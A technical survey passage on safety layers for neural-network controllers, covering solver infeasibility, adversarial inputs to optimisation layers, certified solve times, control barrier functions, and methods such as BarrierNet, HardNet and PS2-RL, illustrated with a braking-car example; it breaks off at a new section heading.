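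Even solvers that check for infeasibility can miss it. Wu, Xiao and Braatz (2025), in *EIQP*, generated 100 random QPs for each condition number of the objective's matrix and added contradictory constraints to them. MATLAB's quadprog missed many of the contradictions, and it missed more as the condition number rose. OSQP missed some even with a limit of 500,000 iterations. Their solver, EIQP, detected all of them, so a controller using it could switch to a backup command each time.

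Another response is to relax the constraints. *A Hybrid Learning-to-Optimize Framework for Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming* (2025) describes a layer that permits violations but penalises them. If the penalty is large enough, the layer returns the solution to the original problem whenever one exists. When none exists, it returns, under mild conditions, a point with the least possible violation. Training can then continue through infeasible problems, but the returned point still violates at least one constraint, as any value of y must when the constraints are y ≥ 2 and y ≤ 1.

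A layer can also fail when feasible outputs do exist. Suppose the equality y₁ + y₂ = 1 appears twice. A line of outputs satisfies it, but the constraint matrix has two identical rows, so it has lost rank. The matrix is therefore singular, with an infinite condition number. A solver that needs full rank may divide by zero and return NaN ("not a number"), the marker for an undefined result. Ordinary checks can miss NaN because a computer treats the comparison "NaN is greater than the limit" as false. A rule that clips a command only if it exceeds its limit therefore leaves NaN unchanged.

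### Crafted inputs and the cost of a repair

Wong and colleagues showed that an attacker can cause this failure. They studied networks whose earlier layers compute the equality constraints Ay = b from the input, and assumed the attacker knows all the weights. In their driving example, the network receives a picture of a traffic sign, the car's speed, the distance to its destination and the gap to the car ahead. The optimisation layer chooses an acceleration and a target speed. Its equalities express the rule on the sign, and fixed inequalities express the car's physical limits. The attacker could change only the picture.

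The most effective attack produced undefined outputs in 100 per cent of trials on this task, on Sudoku puzzles read from images, and on one of two artificial assignment problems, and in 98 per cent of trials on the other assignment problem. Wong and colleagues note that the attack does not apply to ordinary Sudoku, where A is the same for every puzzle. A designer who fixes A can check its rank before deployment, which is much harder if a network computes A from camera images.

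The paper's repair bounds the condition number of A. Before the solver runs, an extra layer computes the singular values σᵢ of A. If σₘₐₓ/σₘᵢₙ exceeds a chosen bound B, the layer raises every singular value below σₘₐₓ/B to that value and rebuilds the matrix. The printed algorithm takes the minimum of σᵢ and σₘₐₓ/B, which would leave a zero singular value at zero, but the text correctly describes taking the maximum. With the repair, none of the attacks produced an undefined output for any of the four values of B tested, which were between 2 and 200.

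However, the output now satisfies A′y = b, where A′ is the altered matrix. Suppose the constraints are y₁ = 1 and 0.0001·y₂ = 0.0002, so y₂ should be 2. The constraint matrix has a condition number of 10,000. With B = 100, the repair changes the second constraint to 0.01·y₂ = 0.0002, which gives y₂ = 0.02. This output violates the original second constraint by only about 0.0002, but y₂ is a hundredth of its correct value.

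Wong and colleagues prove that some solution of the original equations differs from the repaired one by at most κ(A)/B times the size of the repaired solution. In this example the factor is 100, and for an exactly singular matrix it is infinite. They suggest passing the estimate to later parts of the system, which can then decide whether to use the output. The 0 per cent result therefore shows that every output was a number, but it does not show that the outputs obeyed the traffic sign.

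They also argue against switching to a default safe action whenever NaN appears, because the safest action on a motorway depends on the car in front, the need to change lanes and many other circumstances. This is a good argument against a single fixed action, but it does not rule out a backup controller that takes the circumstances into account. Such a controller would need its own safety argument.

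### Deadlines

A correct command is of little use if it arrives late. HardNet-Aff and RAYEN perform a predictable number of operations, but a solver may need many more iterations for one problem than for another. Most solvers cap the number of iterations, but Wu and colleagues call it cheating to treat this cap as a time guarantee, because it limits the time without ensuring accuracy. The same objection applies to Πnet's fixed number of iterations.

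EIQP fixes both. For a QP with n inequalities, including any that keep variables non-negative, and a tolerance ε, it always takes

log((n + 1)/ε) / −log(1 − 0.414213/√(n + 1))

iterations, rounded up. Each iteration shrinks the solver's error measures by the same factor, whatever the data, and solves one linear system by a method whose operation count depends only on the problem's size. A vehicle with two bounded commands and one safety inequality has n = 5, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ takes 85 iterations.

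The tolerance applies to a rescaled version of the problem, so it does not directly limit how far a solution can violate the original constraints. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this with model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem, applies the first command and then plans again. They simulated the AFTI-16 aircraft, with a new command due every 50 milliseconds and ε = 10⁻⁸.

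| Steps planned ahead | Solution time | Average constraint violation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 ms | 0 |
| 10 | 8.7 ms | 0 |
| 15 | 22.8 ms | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 47.6 ms | 0.0009 |
| 25 | 86.3 ms | 0.0103 |

Longer plans improved control but made the problems worse-conditioned. With 15 steps, the average violation was already 10,000 times ε. A smaller ε would remove the violations but take more time, so Wu and colleagues recommend planning ten steps ahead on that computer.

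Solvers with a variable number of iterations can also have a certified maximum. Active-set solvers start with a guess of which inequalities are active and correct it one constraint at a time. In theory, the number of corrections can grow exponentially with the number of variables. *A Unifying Complexity Certification Framework for Active-Set Methods for Convex Quadratic Programming* (Arnström and Axehill, 2020) computes in advance the sequence of guesses for every problem that can arise in a given controller, which gives the exact worst case.

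Solution time depends on the code, the compiler and the processor as well as the number of iterations. *Exact Worst-Case Execution-Time Analysis for Implicit Model Predictive Control* (Arnström, Broman and Axehill, 2023) divides all possible problems into finitely many regions, within each of which the solver executes the same instructions. It then times one problem from each region on the actual hardware, and the longest time is the exact worst case. This requires the processor to start each solution in a known state and never to interrupt it. Wu and colleagues object that such analyses do not cover problems whose data change over time, which would exclude a layer whose constraint matrix depends on the vehicle's position.

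A solver with a certified worst-case running time can be slower on average. The interior-point methods in most commercial software usually need fewer than 50 iterations, but they can diverge on some problems. *A Time-certified Predictor-corrector IPM Algorithm for Box-QP* (Wu, Che and colleagues, 2025) makes an earlier certified method five times faster without weakening its certificate, for problems with only upper and lower limits on each variable. The running time of certified interior-point solvers typically grows as n³·⁵, where n is the problem size, so doubling n makes them take about 11 times as long. *A Quadratic Programming Algorithm with O(n^3) Time Complexity* (2025) reduces this factor to eight, and its introduction stresses that a time certificate also requires a processor with predictable timing.

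A solver can also run out of memory. In *Customized Interior-Point Methods Solver for Embedded Real-Time Convex Optimization*, Jang and Lee (2025) generate C code that solves second-order-cone problems, detects infeasible ones and reserves all its memory in advance.

### Verified solver code

An algorithm's guarantee can fail if the program that implements it contains a mistake. Formal verification addresses this with a computer-checked proof that the code meets a mathematical specification. *Experiments in Verification of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2018) describes a generator that writes an interior-point solver for a particular controller, along with annotations specifying what each part of the code requires and ensures. The analysis tool Frama-C then proves the annotations automatically, but the proof does not account for rounding.

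Cohen, Feron and Garoche (2020), in *Verification and Validation of Convex Optimization Algorithms for Model Predictive Control*, took rounding into account. They chose the ellipsoid method, which is slow but easier to analyse. It begins with an ellipsoid that contains the whole feasible set. Each step cuts the ellipsoid through its centre, discards the half that cannot contain the best solution, and encloses the other half in a new ellipsoid of smaller volume. The program keeps the best feasible centre found so far. With n variables, it reaches a feasible solution within ε of the optimum after

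N = 2n(n + 1) · log(RV/(rε))

steps. Here R is the radius of a ball that contains the feasible set, r is the radius of a ball inside it, and V is the most the objective can vary over the set. The formula therefore assumes that the feasible set is never empty or too thin to hold the smaller ball.

Cohen and colleagues applied the method to landing a laboratory helicopter, for which N, the number of steps, is 5,528. Rounding could shift an ellipsoid enough to exclude the best solution, so the program enlarges each one by a factor of λ = 1.000695. They calculate that this raises the number of steps to 6,817. One solution took about 0.2 seconds on a desktop processor, and the controller needs one every half second.

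They did the rounding analysis by hand and warn that no tool has checked it. The analysis contains an error. Enlarging an n-dimensional ellipsoid by λ multiplies its volume by λⁿ, but their derivation uses λ to the power n/2. With the correct exponent, and n = 16 as their figures imply, the program needs about 8,890 steps. That would still fit within half a second, but a program that stops after 6,817 steps lacks the guarantee.

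*Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code* (2025) first proves properties of a control program in exact arithmetic, then adds explicit bounds on the rounding errors to the formal proof. Existing tools can compute these bounds.

Another approach is to check each answer instead of the whole solver. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) solves linear programs in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and then validates the result with exact fractions. An enforcement layer could also use exact fractions to check its output against linear constraints, which would take far less computation than solving the problem exactly. The check would only detect a wrong output, so the system would still need a backup command.

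### A layer that is feasible at every depth

Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, designed an iterative layer whose output is feasible wherever it stops. The feasible set must be an ellipsoid, given by a centre v and a matrix M with positive eigenvalues:

g(u) = (u − v)ᵀM(u − v) ≤ 1.

The layer starts at v and repeats the following step a fixed number of times, where r is the raw output:

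u ← u − γ[u − r + 2m · g(u)^(k−1) · M(u − v)].

The part u − r moves the point towards the raw output, and the last term pushes it back towards the centre. In the main version, the exponent k rises by one at each step, so the push becomes concentrated near the boundary.

The choice of m and γ keeps every step inside the ellipsoid. Let λ₋ and λ₊ be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M, and let ρ = √g(r), which exceeds 1 when the raw output is infeasible. The conditions are

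m ≥ max(0, ρ − 1)/(2λ₋) and 0 < γ ≤ 1/(1 + (4k − 2)mλ₊).

Findeisen and colleagues prove feasibility by tracking the scaled distance s = √g(u), which is at most 1 inside the ellipsoid. After one step, the new distance is at most (1 − γ)s − 2γmλ₋s^(2k−1) + γρ. The limit on γ keeps this bound from decreasing as s rises to 1, so for a feasible point it is largest at s = 1, where it equals 1 + γ(ρ − 1 − 2mλ₋). The condition on m makes the term in brackets zero or negative, so the new distance is at most 1 and the new point is also feasible.

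For the unit circle and the raw output (3, 4), the smallest permitted m is 2 and the largest first step size is 1/5. The first step goes from (0, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), which is exactly the feasible point nearest the raw output. The layer is slower for elongated ellipsoids. If the constraint is u₁² + 4u₂² ≤ 1 and the raw output is (2, 0), the nearest feasible point is (1, 0), but the first step reaches (0.4, 0) and the tenth reaches about (0.78, 0). Every intermediate point is feasible, and a simple recursion, which can be computed before the layer runs, gives an upper bound on the distance to the feasible point nearest the raw output.

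The layer was tested in simulation on a drone flying through mazes. A planner covers the route with overlapping ellipsoidal cells of permitted positions and velocities. For each cell, there is an ellipse of accelerations that keep the predicted next state inside that cell. A small network proposes an acceleration from laser range measurements, and the layer corrects it in ten steps. Before the network was trained, every flight without the layer hit a wall, while the flights with it avoided the walls but never reached their goals.

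Training through the layer helped when data were scarce. With 10,000 training examples, the drone reached its goal in 102 of 108 flights, compared with 60 when the layer was added only after training. With the full set of about 83,000 examples, the drone reached its goal slightly more often when the layer was added afterwards, in 102 flights compared with 96. The drone did not touch a wall in any of these flights.

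The trained network's infeasible proposals usually lay just outside the ellipse, with a median ρ of about 1.02. For such proposals, the average distance to the nearest feasible acceleration fell from 1.4 m/s² after one step to about 0.1 m/s² after ten. At ρ = 1.5, the distance shrank slowly even over 100 steps.

On one thread of an Apple M3 Max processor, the network and layer took a median of 22 microseconds per command. Replanning with MPC took about 0.8 milliseconds, and a command was due every 100 milliseconds. These times exclude sensing and mapping. Findeisen and colleagues also compiled an earlier version for a Cortex-M4F microcontroller, where it occupied about 36 KiB of permanent memory and had a budget of less than 5 KiB of working memory, so the program fits on a small chip. However, the median time on a laptop processor does not establish the worst case, and they have not yet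 measured whether the program meets its deadline on the microcontroller.

If the designer fixes the coefficients in advance, the layer uses only additions and multiplications, which suits simple hardware with constant timing. But fixed coefficients have to allow for the most extreme raw output, and in the drone test this made the layer so conservative that every flight ran out of time. The successful version recalculates m and γ for each raw output.

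The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but the applied accelerations satisfied the constraint only "to numerical tolerance". If the rounding error has a known bound, enforcing a slightly smaller ellipsoid would keep the accelerations inside the original one. This margin would not have protected against the simulated gusts of wind, which pushed the drone out of its planned cell on some flights even though every acceleration was feasible.

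## From constrained commands to safe trajectories

Under premise 1, the layer returns a feasible command on time whenever one exists. Under premise 2, one always exists, and under premise 3, feasible commands keep the machine in its safe set. Premises 2 and 3 depend on how the machine moves, and both can fail even in a car whose computer makes no mistakes.

### Legal commands that end in a crash

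A car drives at v = 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. Its command is an acceleration u, which the engine and brakes limit to between −5 and 3 m/s². Stopping with full braking takes v²/(2·5) = 40 m.

Suppose the layer enforces two constraints: u stays within its limits, and the car does not reach the obstacle within the next 0.1 seconds. The car travels about 2 m in that time, so it can hold its speed until the obstacle is about 2 m away without violating either constraint. But at that speed it needs 40 m to stop, so a crash is unavoidable once the obstacle is closer than that. Even with full braking from 35 m, the car hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2·5·35), or about 7 m/s.

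The second constraint checks only where the car will be next. A safe constraint has to check whether the car can still stop.

### Forward invariance and control barrier functions

A set of states is forward invariant if the system never leaves it once inside, and control-invariant if some controller within the actuator limits makes it forward invariant. The set of all states with d > 0 is not control-invariant, because a car 35 m away at 20 m/s will leave it even under full braking. Full braking does keep the car inside the set with d ≥ v²/10, so that set is control-invariant. Premise 3 requires a control-invariant set that contains only acceptable states.

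A control barrier function (CBF) turns such a set into a limit on commands. For the car, let h = d − v²/10, the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. Since d shrinks at speed v and v changes at rate u, h changes at the rate

dh/dt = −v − (v/5)·u.

The CBF condition is dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a positive rate that the designer chooses. If the condition holds at every moment, h(t) is at least h(0)·e^(−αt), so a positive margin can shrink but never runs out. With α = 1 per second, the condition becomes

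u ≤ −5 + 5h/v.

The table shows its effect at 20 m/s.

| Distance d | Margin h | CBF condition | Permitted commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | u ≤ 5 | −5 to 3 |
| 60 m | 20 m | u ≤ 0 | −5 to 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | u ≤ −2.5 | −5 to −2.5 |
| 40 m | 0 m | u ≤ −5 | −5 only |
| 35 m | −5 m | u ≤ −6.25 | none |

When h ≥ 0, the right-hand side is at least −5, so full braking always satisfies the condition. Premise 2 therefore holds everywhere in the set, and premise 3 follows from the bound on h(t). At 35 m the feasible set is empty. A car that starts with h ≥ 0 and obeys the condition never reaches that state, but an obstacle that appears late or an error in the measured distance can put it there at once.

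The same construction works for any control-affine system, meaning one of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. The rate of change of h is then linear in u, so the CBF condition is a single linear inequality that depends on the state. HardNet-Aff and the optimisation layers accept constraints of this kind. By definition, h is a CBF only if, at every state in the set, some permitted command satisfies the condition, and someone has to prove this for each machine.

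Proving that a set of states is control-invariant takes one line for a car on a straight road, but for most machines it is the hard part. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest control-invariant set on a grid of states, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) puts the method's practical limit at about four state variables, while a quadrotor model needs ten or more.

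### Barriers that the network can adjust

The rate α determines how early the car has to brake. At 60 m, α = 0.5 requires braking at 2.5 m/s² or more, α = 1 permits coasting, and α = 2 leaves the engine unrestricted. All three require full braking when h reaches zero, so all three are safe, but a low rate makes the car slow down long before it needs to.

*BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) uses the network to set this rate. Its final layer is a QP that minimises ½uᵀHu + Fᵀu subject to the barrier conditions and the actuator limits. From an observation z, such as the location and speed of an obstacle, earlier layers compute H, F and a positive factor p that multiplies the term αh. Training differentiates through the QP, as in OptNet, and adjusts H, F and p so that the output imitates a reference controller. The rest of the barrier condition comes from the equations of motion,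 which the method assumes are known. In the braking example, training could change how early the car brakes but could not move the boundary h = 0.

That reassurance depends on having an h that already accounts for the brakes. BarrierNet can also start from a plainer requirement, such as d ≥ 0. The command doesn't appear in the rate of change of d, which is −v, so one differentiation is not enough. A high-order barrier repeats the step. It defines b₁ = −v + p₁d, and then requires the rate of change of b₁ to be at least −p₂b₁. With constant factors, this gives

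u ≤ p₁p₂d − (p₁ + p₂)v.

With p₁ = p₂ = 1, the condition for a car at 20 m/s and 40 m from the obstacle is u ≤ 0. The layer therefore lets the car coast when only full braking can stop it in time, and soon afterwards no permitted command satisfies the condition. With p₁ = 0.25, full braking always satisfies the condition at speeds up to 20 m/s, but the protected set requires d ≥ 4v. At 20 m/s that is 80 m, twice the stopping distance.

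Xiao and colleagues include the actuator limits in the QP, but the theorem they rely on covers only controllers that satisfy the barrier condition at every moment. When a network sets the factors, someone still has to show that the QP always has a solution.

### HardNet's unicycle test

Min and Azizan used high-order barriers for their unicycle, whose commands are a linear and an angular acceleration. Each of the two elliptical obstacles contributes one barrier condition. The network adds a correction to the command from a nominal controller that ignores the obstacles, and HardNet-Aff enforces both conditions on the sum. They trained the network on simulated one-second trajectories from 1,000 random starting points, with a new command every 0.02 seconds, to minimise a penalty on distance from the target and, much more lightly, on speed and effort.

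The standard control barrier function filter in the comparison solves a quadratic program at every step to find the safe command nearest to the nominal one. The violations in the table are summed over each trajectory, and the values are averages over five runs.

| Method | Cost | Largest violation | Time on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBF filter on the nominal controller | 948 | 0 | 579 ms |
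| HardNet-Aff | 519 | 0 | 2.7 ms |
| Penalised network | 480 | 6.9 | 0.2 ms |
| DC3 | 480 | 6.9 | 15.7 ms |
| Plain network | 422 | 158 | 0.2 ms |

A violation here means that a command broke a barrier condition, which is a stricter requirement than avoiding a collision. In the trajectories that Min and Azizan plotted, the penalised network and DC3 also appear to pass the obstacles without touching them. HardNet-Aff therefore provides a guarantee at an 8 per cent higher cost, but this test does not show that it prevented any crashes the penalised network would have had.

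HardNet-Aff improves greatly on the filter because its network learned to reduce the cost of the whole trajectory, while the filter stays close to a controller that doesn't account for the obstacles. The comparison doesn't include a network trained for low cost and filtered only afterwards, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from training through the layer rather than from training alone.

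More important for premise 2, the experiment's equations don't limit either acceleration. With two commands, HardNet-Aff can take at most two rows of constraints. The two barrier conditions fill both, and limits on the commands would add two more. Without those limits, a feasible command is easy to find. For the car at 35 m, a layer of this kind would return −6.25 m/s², which satisfies its constraints but is more than the brakes can deliver. The zero in the table thus establishes premise 3 for a vehicle with unlimited acceleration, under the known equations of motion.

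### A feasible set that always contains one command

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a network that maps states to commands, by trial and error with a numerical reward. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) introduces PS2-RL, a method that adds a layer to such policies so that commands respect actuator limits and a feasible command always exists. The method builds the safe region from a manoeuvre known to end safely, so it needs no explicit barrier for the whole region.

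1. The designer picks an equilibrium, such as hovering, and a small base set around it. A linear controller provably keeps the system in the base set without exceeding the actuator limits. This is the only part that needs a proof in advance.

2. Reinforcement learning trains a backup policy to reach the base set quickly without leaving the acceptable states. Its value is βᴺ if it arrives safely after N steps, with β slightly below 1, and zero if it fails. Inside the base set, the linear controller takes over.

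3. The protected set consists of all states from which the backup policy reaches the base set within a fixed time T and stays acceptable on the way. Nobody has to compute this set. To find out whether a state belongs to it, the controller simulates the backup policy from there.

4. At every step, the layer runs this simulation from the current state and calculates how a small change in the state would alter each later point. This gives one linear inequality in the current command for each constraint at each simulated moment, plus one or more for the end point. Each has the CBF form, so no margin may shrink too fast.

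5. A second policy, trained for the actual task, proposes a command, and a projection layer returns the nearest one that satisfies all the inequalities and the actuator limits.

The backup policy's command is permitted at every state in the protected set, so the set of permitted commands is never empty there. If the system applies that command, it moves along the path that the layer has just simulated. The predicted state at each future moment then stays the same. Because its margin is non-negative and doesn't change, it satisfies its inequality. The only new part of the simulation is its end, which reaches slightly further into the future. By then the system is already in the base set, and the linear controller keeps it there.

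For the braking car, the backup policy could be full braking and the base set a standstill short of the obstacle. The simulated car stops d − v²/10 from the obstacle, which is h, so the method recovers the same barrier without anyone deriving it. The simulation time T must be at least 4 seconds, the time needed to stop from 20 m/s. If T were 2 seconds, a car at that speed would be outside the protected set even with a clear road ahead.

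A bad backup policy also shrinks the protected set, but it does not make the set unsafe, because the simulation shows where the policy fails. Yun and colleagues can therefore train the policy without verifying it.

### Results in three and ten dimensions

Their smaller test has three state variables: a vehicle's lateral position, speed and heading. The task is to follow a curve that swings 2.5 m to either side, but the lane allows only 1.8 m. The learned backup policy recovered safely from 33 per cent of the states considered, compared with 23 per cent for a hand-designed one. This let the vehicle follow the curve more closely, with a lateral error of 0.53 m instead of 0.97 m. In a separate study with a longer T, the protected set covered 98 per cent of the largest possible set on the cross-section the researchers checked.

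The larger test uses a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. It has to fly a vertical loop with a full flip while staying below a ceiling of 3 m, although the top of the loop is at 3.5 m. The table gives results for ten training runs with 1,000 flights each. The position error is a root mean square, averaged over the middle half of the runs.

| Method | Flights that stayed below the ceiling | Position error |
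|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL | 100% | 0.59 m |
| The same layer with a hand-designed backup policy | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 100% | 1.99 m |
| High-order barrier filter | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Heavy penalty, no layer | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Light penalty, no layer | 47.3% | 1.00 m |

Among the methods without violations, PS2-RL was clearly the most accurate. The heavy penalty was nearly as safe, with a worst violation of 4 mm, but its position error was almost twice that of PS2-RL. The high-order barrier did poorly because its condition involves only the thrust, so the filter could not rotate the quadrotor to keep it below the ceiling.

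When Yun and colleagues removed the layer from the trained controller, every flight broke the limit because the policy had learned to rely on the layer's correction. When they instead added the layer to a policy trained without it, every flight was safe, but tracking was 41 to 45 per cent worse. The layer therefore provides the safety, and training through it improves tracking.

The layer solves a QP with four commands and 110 inequalities, and each decision takes 0.62 milliseconds on a graphics processor. Adding two walls raised the number of inequalities to 312 and the time to 0.82 milliseconds, again with no violations. These are not certified worst-case times. The safety proof assumes exact solutions, but the solver stops at a tolerance of 0.0005 or after 30 iterations, so the first premise needs a separate argument here.

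The guarantee also requires that the system start in the protected set and that its equations of motion be known and free of random disturbances. In their tests, Yun and colleagues accepted only starting states from which the backup policy succeeded. They argue that no formal guarantee is possible without prior knowledge of the dynamics, and they leave uncertain dynamics to future work. They have not tested the method on hardware.

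### Predictive safety filters

PS2-RL follows one fixed backup policy, whereas a predictive safety filter uses model predictive control (MPC) to search for a safe plan at every step. As Krasowski and colleagues describe it, the filter looks for the safe plan whose first command is closest to the proposed one. The plan must stay within the actuator limits, keep every predicted state acceptable, and end in a terminal set, where a known controller can hold the system indefinitely.

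If the model is exact, one successful search guarantees that a valid plan exists at every later step. Suppose the car plans to coast for 0.1 seconds, brake fully until it stops, and then stay put. After it has coasted, the rest of the plan is still valid, and adding one more step of standing still makes it long enough. The same argument applies at each later step. This guarantee is called recursive feasibility, and it is premise 2 for controllers that plan ahead.

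Because the filter can choose among many manoeuvres, it may find a safe plan where a fixed backup policy would fail. But it has to optimise a whole sequence of commands, and that problem is generally not convex when the dynamics are nonlinear. If the solver fails, the controller can follow the rest of the previous plan until the solver finds a new one or the system reaches the terminal set.

Moving obstacles are harder to handle because the terminal set changes with time. A stopped car may be safe now but in another vehicle's way five seconds later. Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to keep the guarantee in that case. They note that designers often settle for a weaker goal that does not count unavoidable collisions caused by others as violations.

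### Between one command and the next

A CBF condition has to hold at every moment, but a digital controller holds each command until the next. Suppose we raise α to 20 per second so that the braking car brakes as late as possible. At 41 m and 20 m/s, the margin h is 1 m and the condition limits acceleration to −5 + 20·5·1/20 = 0 m/s², so the car may coast. In continuous time this is safe, because the limit tightens as soon as the car moves. But if the controller holds that command for 0.1 seconds, the car travels 2 m, and at 39 m it can no longer stop in time.

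As long as the car is not speeding up, a held command reduces h at a rate of at most α times its value at the start of the interval. h therefore stays non-negative if α times the interval is at most 1, but in this example the product is 2. A lower α, more frequent commands, or an extra margin that covers the movement within one interval would restore the guarantee.

Yun and colleagues prove that the system is safe at the moments when commands are issued. They extend this guarantee to the time between commands if the dynamics change smoothly enough and the control rate is "sufficiently fast". Their quadrotor gets 50 commands a second and moves about 9 cm between them at its starting speed of 4.5 m/s. Their layer also checks the simulated backup manoeuvre only every 0.02 seconds, so safety between those checks depends on the same conditions.

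### When the model is wrong

Wet roads break premise 3 without any fault in the layer. If the tyres can deliver only 3 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes 20²/6, or about 67 m. At 60 m the layer still calculates a margin of 20 m and permits coasting. Even if the car brakes at full force from there, it hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s. The error doesn't show until h falls below zero, when the car is too close to stop on a wet road. PS2-RL would have the same problem, because it would simulate the backup manoeuvre with more braking than the wet road allows.

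The usual remedy is to add an unknown disturbance to the equations of motion, assume it stays within a known bound, and require the barrier condition to hold for every such disturbance. For the car, this amounts to using h = d − v²/6 on all roads. The car is then safe on wet roads, but at 20 m/s on dry roads it keeps 27 m more distance than it needs.

Krasowski and colleagues require a conformant model, one whose predictions include everything the real system can do. The model may be much simpler than the system if its disturbance bound is wide enough. Engineers can test for conformance by checking that the model reproduces recorded behaviour, but passing this test with recordings from dry roads doesn't show that the model is conformant on wet ones. The disturbance bound therefore remains an assumption, and the layer's guarantee depends on it being correct.

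### Treating the network's error as a disturbance

The same idea can transfer a guarantee from an MPC controller to a network that imitates it, without an enforcement layer. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) first choose a limit ε on how far the network's command may differ from the MPC command. If a change in the command changes the next state by at most L_u times as much, the network's error acts like a disturbance of size at most L_u·ε. They then design the MPC controller to withstand any disturbance up to that size.

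To do so, they tighten the constraints on the predicted states. A disturbance now can grow later, because a difference between two states can increase by a factor of up to L_x per step. After n steps, the accumulated deviation is at most

L_u·ε·(L_xⁿ − 1)/(L_x − 1),

so the planned state must keep at least this distance from the edge of the acceptable set. They also tighten the limits on the commands by ε. Under further conditions on the terminal set, the optimisation problem stays feasible forever if it is feasible at the start, even though the network's command replaces the optimal one.

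The remaining step is to prove that the network's error stays below ε at every relevant state, including those between training examples. Alsmeier and colleagues do this using how densely the examples cover the states and how fast the MPC command and the network's output can each change from one state to another. If the error is small at an example and neither function changes quickly, the error is also small nearby. This deterministic proof replaces the statistical tests of earlier work.

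An enforcement layer guarantees its constraints for any weights, whereas this certificate applies to one trained network and must be renewed after retraining. In return, the system needs no solver in operation. But the method can be very conservative. If L_x is 1.1, the margin is 57 times its one-step size after 20 steps and more than 1,100 times after 50. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that the tightening can, in extreme cases, make the problem infeasible. They tested their controller in simulation on a chemical reactor with four state variables. Their disturbance bound covers only the network's error, so model error would need a separate allowance.

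### Projection, replacement or masking

Once a designer knows which commands are safe, projection is one way to ensure that only those are executed. Krasowski and colleagues describe two others, replacement and masking. Replacement swaps an unsafe command for a safe one, either drawn at random or taken from a backup controller. Masking removes unsafe commands before the policy chooses.

They compared all three methods, using the same control-invariant set for each, on a pendulum and on a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and is subject to bounded random disturbances. They trained with five versions of common reinforcement learning algorithms, ten times each. All three methods prevented every constraint violation, while unprotected policies kept violating the constraints even after training had converged. On the quadrotor, replacement had the highest average reward and intervened least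 often.

Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the designer already has a CBF or an MPC formulation. One reason is that projection moves an unsafe command to the boundary of the safe commands, which often takes the system to a state with few safe commands left. After several unsafe proposals in a row, hardly any remain. In the braking example, if the policy keeps commanding more speed, projection applies the least braking that the condition allows at each step, so the car approaches the obstacle with a steadily shrinking margin. Small numerical errors can then make the optimisation problem infeasible, so the system needs a backup controller anyway. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that future methods project to a point some way inside the safe set.

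Masking works well when the policy chooses from a short list of actions. For continuous commands, Krasowski and colleagues propose a formula that rescales the full range of commands to a safe range, but both ranges must be boxes with the same centre. This is restrictive for the braking car, whose full range, −5 to 3, is centred at −1. At 60 m the safe commands run from −5 to 0, but the largest box centred at −1 that fits inside them is −2 to 0, which rules out hard braking. At 40 m only −5 is safe, so no suitable box exists.

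How the policy learns also affects the comparison. In the main test, the algorithms learned as if the system had carried out the policy's own proposal, and projection did much worse than replacement. A small penalty for each unsafe proposal raised the rewards of both methods above the average for the unprotected policies. The penalty and the hard constraint work well together here because the penalty trains the policy to propose safe commands and the constraint handles the unsafe ones it still proposes.

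PS2-RL, by contrast, gives some evidence for projection. Its comparison includes model predictive shielding, a replacement method that carries out the proposed command if a recovery policy could still reach the base set afterwards, and otherwise switches to the recovery policy. On the quadrotor, shielding's position error was more than three times that of PS2-RL, and in the lane-keeping test shielding left the safe set in 2.2 per cent of episodes. But its task policy had trained without the shield, while PS2-RL's had trained through the projection, and the two methods also trained their recovery policies differently. The results favour projection when the policy trains through it and the set behind it is large, but they do not show that projection would beat a replacement method whose policy had trained with the replacements in place.

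## Constraints built from perceived states

Premises 1 to 3 concern commands computed from the true state x, but a car has only an estimate, x̂. The layer therefore enforces C(x̂), while safety depends on C(x). Premise 4 holds if every command in C(x̂) also lies in C(x).

Suppose the braking car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 35 m from an obstacle, but its perception software estimates the distance as 45 m. The calculated margin h is then 5 m, so the layer permits any acceleration u ≤ −3.75 m/s². Braking at 3.75 m/s² satisfies this constraint, but a collision is already unavoidable because stopping takes 40 m even with full braking. If the software keeps overestimating the distance by 10 m and the car always brakes as gently as the layer allows, it hits the obstacle at nearly 10 m/s, compared with about 7 m/s under full braking.

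The same error could have put the car in this position. The table shows the accelerations at 20 m/s when the software overestimates every distance by 10 m.

| True distance | Perceived distance | Safe commands, C(x) | Commands the layer permits, C(x̂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 70 m | −5 to 0 | −5 to 2.5 |
| 50 m | 60 m | −5 to −2.5 | −5 to 0 |
| 40 m | 50 m | −5 only | −5 to −2.5 |
| 35 m | 45 m | none | −5 to −3.75 |

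At 50 m the car could still stop in time, but the layer permits coasting. The problem would not appear in a log of constraint violations, because the software calculates violations from the same wrong distance.

Missing an obstacle altogether is worse. Only detected obstacles contribute inequalities, so at 35 m the layer would permit everything from full braking to full acceleration. A partial defence is to build the constraint from the stretch of road the sensors have confirmed is clear, so that missing information shortens the available distance. This still fails if the software reports a blocked road as clear.

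### BarrierNet behind a camera

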